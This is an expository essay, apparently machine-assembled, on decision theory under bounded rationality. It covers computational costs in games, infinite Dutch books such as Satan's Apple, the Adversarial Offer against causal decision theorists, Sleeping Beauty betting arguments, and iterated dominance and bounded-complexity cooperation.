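Halpern and Pass apply the same idea to games by having each player choose a program and reducing the player's payoff for the computation it uses. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose two players repeat this game for a known number of rounds. Tit for tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move.

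If computation doesn't reduce a player's payoff, tit for tat is weakly dominated. A player who follows it until the last round and then defects earns 2 more if tit for tat would have cooperated in that round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards, and the same amount otherwise. But this player has to keep track of the round, whereas tit for tat needs no memory if each player sees the other's last move.

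Suppose the game lasts 20 rounds and each round's payoff counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Defecting in the last round then gains a player 2 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.24. If using memory lowers the player's payoff by more than this, the gain isn't worth it, and it is an equilibrium for both players to follow tit for tat. They cooperate throughout and each earns about 24, whereas two players who always defected would each lose about 24. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If the counter makes them defect more, remembering the round was probably a burden.

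If computation lowers players' payoffs, a game may also have no Nash equilibrium. Without that reduction, every game with a finite number of players and options has one, provided players can randomise. In the equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors, each player chooses each move a third of the time. Suppose using a program that randomises lowers a player's payoff by 2, while using one that always plays the same move lowers it by 1. A player who randomises could switch to always playing the move that does best on average against the opponent's program. This does at least as well in the game and has a smaller deduction, so neither player will randomise in equilibrium. But if each always plays a single move, at least one of them could do better by switching.

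Even free coin tosses don't always solve this problem. No fixed number of tosses can produce a chance of exactly one third, so a player whose computation is free only up to some limit can approximate the equilibrium closely but can't reach it. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists even when thinking lowers a player's payoff, as long as randomising is completely free. Their proof assumes that players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs, that the game has finitely many types of private information, and that a computer can calculate its probabilities and payoffs.

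### Deciding how long to decide

In these games, running a program lowers a player's payoff, but working out which program is best does not. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and say that their model suits players with enough experience to know how every program behaves. A player without that experience has to think about which program to use, then about how long to spend on that question, and so on without end.

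The stopping illustration has the same gap, because the agent needs to know the curve before it can calculate that it should stop after three hours. It could reasonably guess instead. Stopping after two hours would raise the total expected cost from 20 to about 23.5, and stopping after four would raise it to about 21.8. If the guess will be off by no more than an hour, the agent shouldn't spend more than about 3.5 on improving it, and deciding how to improve it should matter even less. In this case the regress soon stops being worth pursuing, though the agent can know this only if it already has some idea of the curve.

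Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than making the original decision. In chess, for example, working out which lines of play to examine may take longer than examining them.

A designer or learning procedure can avoid the regress of reasoning about how long to reason by choosing the agent's program in advance. The agent then doesn't have to justify how long it thinks. Finding the program still takes work, but one search can serve thousands of later decisions.

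Russell and Subramanian also show that a program can sometimes do well even when its deadline is unknown. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then two, then four, and so on, and gives its best answer when it receives a signal that time is up. In their simple model, if this program runs on a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadlines. But if there is no deadline and each hour of delay makes an answer less valuable, the program also needs a rule for how good an answer is worth waiting for. Working out that rule takes further reasoning, which brings back the regress.

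### When searching deeper gives worse moves

The harm from extra thinking discussed so far comes only from the resources it uses. Orton (2021), in *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints*, cites models by Nau, Beal and Pearl from 1979 and 1980 in which searching further ahead itself makes a game-playing program play worse. In practice, deeper search usually improves play, and later researchers proposed models in which it does not make play worse.

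A small calculation shows how both results are possible. Suppose a program has to choose between two moves, one that wins against best play and one that loses. It searches ahead from each, estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming each side picks the move that looks best for it. Every position offers two moves, and each estimate has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the two original moves look equally good, the program picks one at random.

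In the first version of the game, the winners of the final positions are unrelated to one another, and whoever is about to move wins about 62 per cent of these positions. This proportion stays the same at every level of the tree. In the second version, whichever side is winning after the program's move is also winning in every position the search reaches.

| Further moves searched | Chance of the losing move, unrelated positions | Chance of the losing move, lasting advantage |
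|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3% |

When positions are unrelated, one wrong guess can easily change the program's conclusion, and a deeper search adds more guesses that could be wrong. If one side has a lasting advantage, though, several guesses usually have to be wrong together to change the conclusion, which becomes less likely as the search goes deeper. Real games are presumably more often like this, since a player who is a queen ahead in chess tends to stay ahead for the next few moves.

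The first version doesn't contradict Good's theorem, even though the extra search carries no penalty. The program treats its estimates of the final positions as certain and doesn't use its earlier estimates of nearer ones. A coherent agent would treat all these estimates as fallible evidence and update on them together, so it could never expect to choose worse by searching deeper. But that updating also takes computation, and a program without enough computing power for it may do better with a shallower search.

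## Sure losses that unlimited reasoning does not remove

The program that played worse when it searched deeper lacked the computing power to weigh all its estimates together. An ideal agent has that power, and if its credences are also coherent, no finite set of bets at its prices can guarantee it a loss, as Lehman and Kemeny proved. But their theorem doesn't cover infinite sets of bets, bets made at different times by an agent that forgets what it has done, or offers that depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. In these cases, an agent can reason flawlessly and still follow a dominated strategy.

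### When every option is dominated

Suppose a player can name any whole number and receive that many dollars. Naming 1,001 strictly dominates naming 1,000, and every other number is likewise dominated by the next, so she follows a dominated strategy whatever she names. Neither better reasoning nor commitment can prevent this, because there is no undominated option. She still ends up richer than she started, so she doesn't suffer a sure loss.

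Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a case in which God lets a person choose any finite lifespan. If her utility rises towards a limit as her life gets longer, she can come very close to that limit by choosing a long enough life. If every extra year is worth as much as the last, her utility has no limit to approach. They conclude that we can only rank the options, with two years better than one, for example, and that the question of which to choose has no answer.

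A limit on the player's abilities would restore a best option. A machine that can print at most 100 digits should print 100 nines. Without the limit, it could win more money, but every strategy would be dominated.

### Satan's Apple

In another of their puzzles, the agent is ruined. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

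Satan tells Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gets her more apple without a penalty. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose the Garden anyway and might as well have the extra piece. Either way, she does better to take piece 1. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and loses the Garden.

If Eve makes a single decision about the whole apple, more careful reasoning lets her avoid the loss. If there were ten pieces, she could correctly infer from Satan's argument that taking all ten is best. With infinitely many pieces the inference fails, because taking none is better than taking all. She should take some finite number, although a larger finite number would always have been better.

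Reasoning doesn't prevent her loss if she has to decide about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she is certain that her choice about one piece won't influence her later choices, Satan's argument gives her a good reason to take each piece as it comes. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. She could plan to stop after a million, but if she can reconsider the plan, the next piece will still be worth taking.

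An irrevocable commitment would save her, but it would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that after she stops, she still has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others. She will then take infinitely many with probability 1. If that chance instead halved with each piece, she would take only finitely many.

Eve might also avoid the loss by following evidential decision theory. Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom cares only about her and decides about one piece. Under causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would bring about, adviser 37 should recommend taking his piece, because he can't affect the others. An evidential decision theorist in his place might refuse it, because if the advisers think alike, his refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too. Arntzenius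 and colleagues reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists.

### Bets that grow without limit

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee described a Dutch book against anyone whose utility has no upper limit. Suppose a gambler values every dollar equally, however many he has. A bookie will toss a fair coin until it lands tails and offers him an infinite series of bets, which begins as follows:

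| Bet | He loses | He wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

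Each bet's possible loss is double the previous bet's plus $2, and its possible win is double the previous bet's plus $3. Every bet has a positive expected value, so the gambler accepts them all. If the first tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on the first bet and loses $4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 and loses $10. Whichever toss it comes on, he loses $1 overall.

If the gambler stops after ten bets, he loses $1 with probability 511/512, wins $3,069 with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise breaks even, for an expected gain of just under $2. Each further bet halves his chance of winning and roughly doubles the prize, which keeps the expected gain near $2, but if he accepts every bet, he has no chance of winning.

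If the gambler must decide about all the bets at once, he can accept a large finite number of them, but no finite number is best. If the bookie offers them one at a time and the gambler can't commit himself to stopping, he faces the same problem as Eve.

The usual remedy is to require a rational agent's utility to have an upper limit. Suppose the gambler doesn't care about winnings beyond $1 billion. The first 28 bets together are worth about $2 to him, but the first 29 are worth 86 cents, and the first 30 are worth less than nothing. He should therefore stop at 28, which protects him from this Dutch book.

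Requiring bounded utility doesn't help Eve, whose utility could easily be bounded already, since only one apple and one Garden are at stake. It also excludes preferences that seem reasonable. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a man who says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra years of life, however small, to a certain dollar, provided the number of years is large enough. If the chance is p, those years must be worth more than 1/p times as much to him as the dollar. Since p can be arbitrarily small, his utility has no upper limit. They see nothing incoherent in what he says, and are unwilling to call him irrational merely to block a Dutch book.

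### Fair lotteries with infinitely many tickets

Credences can also lead to a sure loss even when the stakes are small. Suppose God will choose one of infinitely many planets, and the angel Gabriel thinks that all are equally likely. His credence in each planet must then be smaller than any positive fraction. Satan offers him a separate bet on each planet. Gabriel loses $2 if God chooses planet n, and otherwise wins $1/2ⁿ. Each bet looks favourable, but if he takes them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the rest.

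Gabriel would be safe if his credences were countably additive, which means that his credence that one of an infinite list of incompatible possibilities is true equals the sum of his credences in each. His credences in the individual planets would then have to add up to 1. But he would find the bet on planet n favourable only if his credence in that planet were below half of 1/2ⁿ. If he found every bet favourable, his credences would add up to less than one half, so he would have to refuse at least one. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires countable additivity, and Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case, involving a dartboard with uncountably many points, in which an agent with countably additive credences can still be open to a Dutch book.

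Pruss shows in *Strict Dominance and Symmetry* that dominance can also conflict with symmetry in a single choice with bounded payoffs. In a fair lottery with a ticket for every integer, one wager pays more the higher the winning number is, but never more than $1. A second wager pays what the first would have paid if the winning number had been one higher, so it always pays more. But the wagers differ only in how we number the tickets, so an agent who considers all tickets equally likely should apparently be indifferent between them.

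Some philosophers doubt that a lottery like this is possible, so Pruss constructs a similar pair of wagers on a fair spinner. They differ only by an extra rotation after the spin, and one pays more wherever the spinner stops. The construction requires the axiom of choice, a widely accepted principle of set theory, and nobody could determine what such a wager should pay. Pruss therefore suggests that the ban on strictly dominated options might apply only to wagers that someone could physically carry out.

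### Whether these losses are a failure of rationality

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a Dutch book containing infinitely many bets doesn't show that the agent is irrational. The argument from a Dutch book to irrationality depends on the assumption that someone who finds each bet favourable must also find the whole set favourable. Eve's case is a counterexample for infinite sets, because each piece of apple is worth taking whatever she does about the others, but the whole apple isn't. Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that her sequence of choices could be irrational when no single choice in it is. In their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, and that inability isn't a defect in her reasoning.

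*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* notes that Eve's situation closely resembles having circular preferences. She prefers two pieces to one, three to two, and so on, yet prefers no pieces to all of them. Agents like her can be money-pumped even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

Meacham (2010) disputes the defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that if we excuse a decision rule whenever it brings disaster only to agents who can't bind themselves, we get surprising results in several other debates in decision theory, and he suggests that we shouldn't excuse it. Some of those debates are about predicted choices, where a causal decision theorist also does better by committing in advance.

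The dispute doesn't change how exposed Eve and the gambler are. Their exposure matters little in practice, because no exploiter can make infinitely many offers or pay unlimited winnings. But an exploiter who can predict an agent's choices can exploit the agent with finitely many offers and limited winnings.

### Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree most famously about Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the closed one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the person would take only that box. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box because that choice is strong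 evidence that it contains the million.

In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists usually leave with less money than people who take only one box, but they can reply that the predictor gave them a worse set of boxes. Any decision theory will do badly if somebody rewards people for following a different one. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore look for a case in which the agent chooses to pay even though he could have walked away without losing anything.

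In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and the buyer and seller both believe her prediction is 75 per cent likely to be right. The box he buys will contain $3 only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average and the seller can expect a profit of 25 cents.

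A causal decision theorist will buy one anyway, because he holds his credences about yesterday's prediction fixed while he compares his options.

| Seller's prediction | Buyer's credence | Box 1 contains | Box 2 contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will buy box 1 | 0.5 | $0 | $3 |
| He will buy box 2 | 0.3 | $3 | $0 |
| He will buy neither | 0.2 | $3 | $3 |

By these credences, box 1 contains $3 with probability 0.5 and box 2 with probability 0.7. After paying $1, he expects to gain 50 cents from box 1 or $1.10 from box 2, so he buys box 2. He would buy a box whatever his credences. Every prediction leaves $3 in at least one box, so the probabilities that the two boxes contain money add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 0.5 or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him.

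Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. He may even have known beforehand that he would. An evidential decision theorist takes this into account before choosing and buys nothing.

The buyer loses only on average, because the box might contain $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and, like an outside observer, he expects to lose 25 cents on average from that purchase. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money.

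This resembles the scheme in which a person with Allais preferences pays an exploiter to go away, but the buyer here has coherent preferences and credences. More reasoning wouldn't help him, because he has already predicted his own behaviour correctly. A binding commitment to buy nothing on Tuesday would remove the sure loss, as would following evidential decision theory on Tuesday. Following it only on Monday would not, because he would still expect to buy a box the next day and would pay to avoid doing so.

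### Defending the causal decision theorist

The buyer would be safe if nobody could predict him, but the seller only needs to predict him slightly better than chance. If she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills, the buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, and the seller makes about 5 cents on average. People are at least this predictable when they play Rock-Paper-Scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller can also predict a deterministic computer program perfectly if she has its source code.

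The buyer could instead choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then find $3 half the time and make 50 cents on average. But under standard causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never strictly better than choosing a box directly, so a buyer who follows the theory needn't toss it. And if the seller can see the coin, she can empty both boxes whenever he uses it. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so he would choose without it and be predictable again.

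One refinement of causal decision theory requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. No choice is ratifiable here, because if the buyer is certain he will buy one box, the other probably contains money. If he is certain he will buy neither, both probably contain money.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz argues that the buyer should use his credences at the moment of choice. As the buyer leans towards one box, he becomes more confident that it is empty, so he shouldn't settle on either. If the predictor can't foresee how his indecision will end, he can expect to make money and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, he has no stable choice, and Schwarz thinks rationality may then neither permit nor forbid anything. In that case, a buyer who expects to end up with a box would be right to pay the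 20 cents, though Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be.

He finds a case by Dmitri Gallow harder to dismiss. A person takes one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has filled the boxes based on its prediction of which one the person will end up with.

| Predicted final box | A contains | B contains | C contains |
|---|---|---|---|
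| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

Suppose the person has taken A. If she expects to keep it, B probably contains $100 and A nothing. If she expects to switch to B, B probably contains nothing and A −$100. Either way, B appears to be worth $100 more than A, and switching costs $60, so a causal decision theorist switches. If the predictor is infallible, she always ends up with an empty box and loses $60, whichever box she took first. An evidential decision theorist keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem and replies that the set-up favours the evidential decision theorist, because the predictor has put nothing in her first box and −$100 in the causal decision theorist's.

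Causal decision theorists can also defend the 20-cent payment by pointing out that an agent may reasonably see a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, for example, they would pay to commit themselves to one box before the prediction, because the commitment would affect the prediction. After the prediction, committing can no longer affect it, so they take both boxes. But in the opt-out case the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore think this defence fails.

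Two modifications would keep more of the theory. In one, the buyer would follow on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday, much as a resolute chooser does. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, but he would still buy a box and lose money on average. This proposal also lets trivial decisions affect important ones. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen before her first decision, she takes one box, but only because she made the peppermint decision before the scan.

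Alternatively, the buyer could hold several sets of credences and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. One set might imply that box 1 is probably empty and another that box 2 is, so he would buy neither. He could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so gains $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. This removes the loss, but he has to give up maximising expected utility with a single set of credences.

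*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* suggests changing the account of causation instead. It describes a scheme that tricks agents who think of causes as physical processes ordered in time, and proposes an additional axiom to fix this.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to standard causal decision theory. That seems right if the question is whether a causal decision theorist can avoid exploitation by a good predictor. But evidential decision theorists also sometimes pay to restrict their own later choices. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidential decision theorist will take both once she has seen what they contain. Before she sees them, she would pay to commit herself to taking only one. An agent who could be relied on to leave the $1,000 would get the $1 million without paying.

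### An offer that no all-knowing agent can evaluate

Oesterheld and colleagues reduce the Adversarial Offer to a choice between two options. The safe option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

| What the program chooses | Safe option pays | Other option pays |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.5 | 1 |
| Other option | 0.5 | 0 |

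The option the program doesn't choose is always worth more than the one it chooses. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical truth, including what its own program will output, and always chooses the option it knows to be worth more. If it knew it would choose the safe option, it would know the other was worth 1 and choose that instead. If it knew it would choose the other option, it would know that option was worth 0 and choose the safe one. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist.

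More reasoning can't solve this problem, because the contradiction comes from assuming that the agent has already done all possible reasoning. An agent that doesn't know its choice in advance avoids this contradiction. The most it can get is 0.5, because the option that offers 1 becomes worthless if the agent takes it. The boundedly rational inductive agents described earlier learn from their rewards to take the safe option.

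### Sleeping Beauty

Forgetting can have effects similar to prediction, since an agent that can't tell two occasions apart will presumably choose the same way on both. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of the first awakening. Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Halfers say 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

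The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, presents it with these gains and losses:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | No bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer considers each bet fair, and the bookie can adjust the stakes slightly to make her strictly prefer to accept. A thirder refuses the waking bets because she expects to lose about 3.3 on each (2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 10).

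However, the book works only against halfers who are causal decision theorists. An evidential decision theorist who considers a bet on waking assumes that if she accepts it and the coin landed tails, she accepts on the other day too. She therefore expects accepting to gain 10 after heads and lose 20 after tails, so she refuses even with a credence of 1/2 in heads.

In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) argues on these grounds that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. In a later paper, Briggs proves that both pairings are immune to Dutch books if Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. A causal thirder gives tails twice the weight because it involves two awakenings. An evidential halfer doesn't, but she counts the winnings or losses from both awakenings, so she accepts the same bets.

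An evidential thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her 2/3 credence in tails and again in the payoff she expects from accepting a bet. Suppose a bookie offers her a fair bet on Sunday that gains 25 on heads and loses 25 on tails, and then a bet at each awakening that loses 30 on heads and gains 10 on tails. When she wakes, she takes accepting as evidence that she accepts at both tails awakenings, so she values it at 1/3 × (−30) + 2/3 × 20, or about 3.3, and accepts. She loses 5 in total however the coin landed.

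A fair Dutch book must not rely on information that Beauty lacks. Suppose that on Sunday a bookie sells a thirder a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on heads, and that on Monday only, he sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 however the coin lands. But if he also had to offer the second ticket on Tuesday, she would gain 5 after tails. And if she knows that he makes the offer only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then falls to 1/2, and she refuses the ticket.

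Telling Beauty the day can create a legitimate Dutch book against some halfers. If she is such a halfer, she wakes with a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails awakenings. If she then learns that it is Monday and updates in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. She would pay 15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays 30 on tails, and 20 on Monday, after learning the day, for one that pays 30 on heads, so she loses 5 however the coin lands. This works whether she is a causal or an evidential decision theorist. It fails against "double-halfers", who keep a credence of 1/2 in heads even after learning that it is Monday.

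### Rooms of different colours

Conitzer found that Beauty, as an evidential decision theorist, loses her immunity to sure loss if her surroundings can vary. In his version, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets the first awakening. One coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second coin decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If Tuesday's room is grey, she wakes in a white or black room only once. Otherwise, she wakes in one of each. A bookie offers her a bet on Sunday, and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

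| Bet | Second coin lands grey | Second coin lands opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: pay 20, receive 42 if grey | +22 | −20 |
| First white or black room: pay 24, receive 33 if opposite | −24 | +9 |
| Second white or black room: same bet | No bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Any expected utility maximiser accepts the Sunday bet, which gains 1 on average. Halfers and thirders agree that when she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and that the second coin landed "opposite" in two of them. A causal decision theorist values the bet at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses it.

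An evidential decision theorist reasons that she would do the same in a black room, because the rooms differ only in colour. Accepting therefore gains her 18 over both days if the coin landed "opposite". She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in a black room, so she loses 2 whatever happens, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

Conitzer explains the mistake as a kind of selection bias. In a white room, she counts what she would win in a black room if the coin landed "opposite". Accepting in a black room would lose money only if she woke in a black room and then a grey one, and she leaves that case out because seeing white has ruled it out. On Sunday, before any case has been ruled out, a plan to accept the waking bets has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

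Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The story could also include a brain scan showing that room colour doesn't affect how Beauty makes decisions. The scheme still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

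Further reasoning won't help Beauty either, because she can know the bookie's whole strategy and still accept the bets. She could avoid the loss by following causal decision theory, or by irrevocably committing on Sunday to refuse the bets offered when she wakes. But causal decision theorists are exposed to the Adversarial Offer, which evidential decision theorists avoid, so neither theory in its standard form protects an agent against both losses.

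*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers against Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem, and that Beauty can in any case refuse to play. Giving up causal decision theory protects her from Hitchcock's Dutch book, but if she adopts evidential decision theory instead, she is exposed to Conitzer's. Refusing to play protects her from any Dutch book, but she then no longer bets according to her credences. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues instead that a halfer's vulnerability doesn't show that she is irrational.

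Conitzer's scheme also works without memory loss. He replaces the two awakenings with two women who think exactly alike and share a bank account. One wakes when the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other when she would have woken in a black one. They can't communicate. If they are evidential decision theorists, each assumes that the other will choose as she does, so both accept the waking bets and together they lose 2. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss doesn't come from a conflict of interest, because the two women want exactly the same thing. If they had been able to commit beforehand to refusing the waking bets, they could have kept the average gain of 1 from Sunday.

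## What better reasoning achieves against other reasoners

The two women in Conitzer's example could predict each other because they thought exactly alike. In most games, players have to work out what others will do from what the others want and believe. By reasoning this way, they can discover that a strategy is a mistake even when no other strategy dominates it at the outset. How much this helps depends on the game and on how well the other players reason.

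### Eliminating strategies in steps

*Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) gives a small example in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Top strictly dominates bottom, and the row player can see this without thinking about the column player. Neither of the column player's strategies dominates the other, because left is better against top and right is better against bottom. But a column player who believes the row player is rational can rule out bottom, and left then dominates right. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

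Other games need longer chains of reasoning. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) describes a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. Each wants to be as close as possible to two thirds of the average of the other two players' numbers. That target can't be higher than 6⅔, so 7 is always closer to it than 8, 9 or 10.

| Step | What a player must believe | Highest possible target | Numbers left |
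|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the others' reasoning | 6⅔ | 1 to 7 |
| 2 | The others are rational | 4⅔ | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | The others also believe that everyone is rational | 3⅓ | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | The same, with one more layer of belief | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | The same, with another layer | 1⅓ | 1 |

Each step after the first requires another layer of belief about other people's beliefs. After five steps only one number is left, so a sixth step would eliminate nothing.

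The reasoning stops sooner if a player can't rely on everyone else. Suppose two players are adults and the third is a child who they think might choose any number. The adults can narrow their own choices to 1–7, then 1–6, then 1–5, but no further.

If the child is a genius and assumes that the adults know it, she will follow all five steps and choose 1. But if both adults choose 5, her target is 3⅓, so 3 would have been much better. If she had known how little the adults thought of her, she would have narrowed her choices no further than 1, 2 and 3. Her choice of 1 isn't dominated, because the adults might also have chosen 1, but it relies on the adults reasoning further than they do.

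### When the order of elimination matters

In a finite game, eliminating strictly dominated strategies leads to the same result in any order, but eliminating weakly dominated strategies can lead to different results depending on the order.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both top and bottom. If we delete top first, right weakly dominates left, and the row player gets 2. If we delete bottom first, left weakly dominates right, and the row player gets 1. The column player has a reason to avoid left only if the row player might choose bottom, and to avoid right only if the row player might choose top. Since both top and bottom are weakly dominated, it's unclear which possibility the column player should take seriously.

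The order of deletion also affects how hard the reasoning is. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel showed in 1993 that some questions about eliminating weakly dominated strategies are NP-complete, and Conitzer and Sandholm extended their results in 2005. With strict dominance, a program can delete strategies as it finds them and finish in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. With weak dominance, checking whether a strategy is currently dominated is easy, but deciding whether some order of deletions would eventually eliminate it is NP-complete.

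### A dominated strategy and a bad outcome

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows that players can avoid every dominated strategy and still do badly. These are the payoffs that Halpern and Pass used.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating whatever the other does, so cooperating is strictly dominated. Two players who understand this both defect and lose 3 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had cooperated. Neither has chosen a dominated strategy, because dominance compares strategies that one player can choose, and neither player can choose mutual cooperation alone. A player who switched to cooperating while the other defected would lose 5 instead of 3.

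Repeating the game doesn't help perfect reasoners if they know when it will end. Suppose they play 100 rounds. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both defect in that round, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier round too. Each player loses 300 in total.

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that players can rationally cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited. They still maximise utility and know everything about the game. Using memory doesn't lower anyone's payoff, as it does in Halpern and Pass's version.

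To see why this works, suppose each player chooses a machine with at most 99 internal states to play the 100 rounds. One player's machine cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, which takes only two states. The other machine therefore faces only cooperation until it defects. During that time, if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the moves that followed. Since it has at most 99 states, it must defect by round 99 if it is ever going to defect. Defecting in round 99 gains it 2 but loses it 6 in round 100.

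Neither player can therefore do better than cooperating throughout, and each earns 300. With 100 states, a machine could count to the last round and defect there without punishment, so cooperation would unravel from that round back. An extra state gives each player a better reply to a cooperative opponent, but this way of sustaining cooperation fails when both players have the extra state.

Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that cooperation is possible even if both machines have enough states to count the rounds, as long as the size of at least one grows less than exponentially with the length of the game. Roughly, the players begin with complicated patterns of moves, and tracking these leaves the machines too little memory to count the rounds.

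### Arbitrage against a group

Nau and McCardle study when an outside observer can make a sure profit from a group of players. They assume that a player who chooses one strategy over another will also accept a bet that pays the chosen strategy's payoff minus the other's. The observer sets the stakes before the game, without knowing what anyone will choose, and each bet applies only if the player makes the relevant choice.

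In their two-by-two game, the observer can bet against bottom with a stake of 2 and against right with a stake of 1.

| Strategies played | Observer's gain from row player | Observer's gain from column player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom, left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, right | 2 | −1 | 1 |

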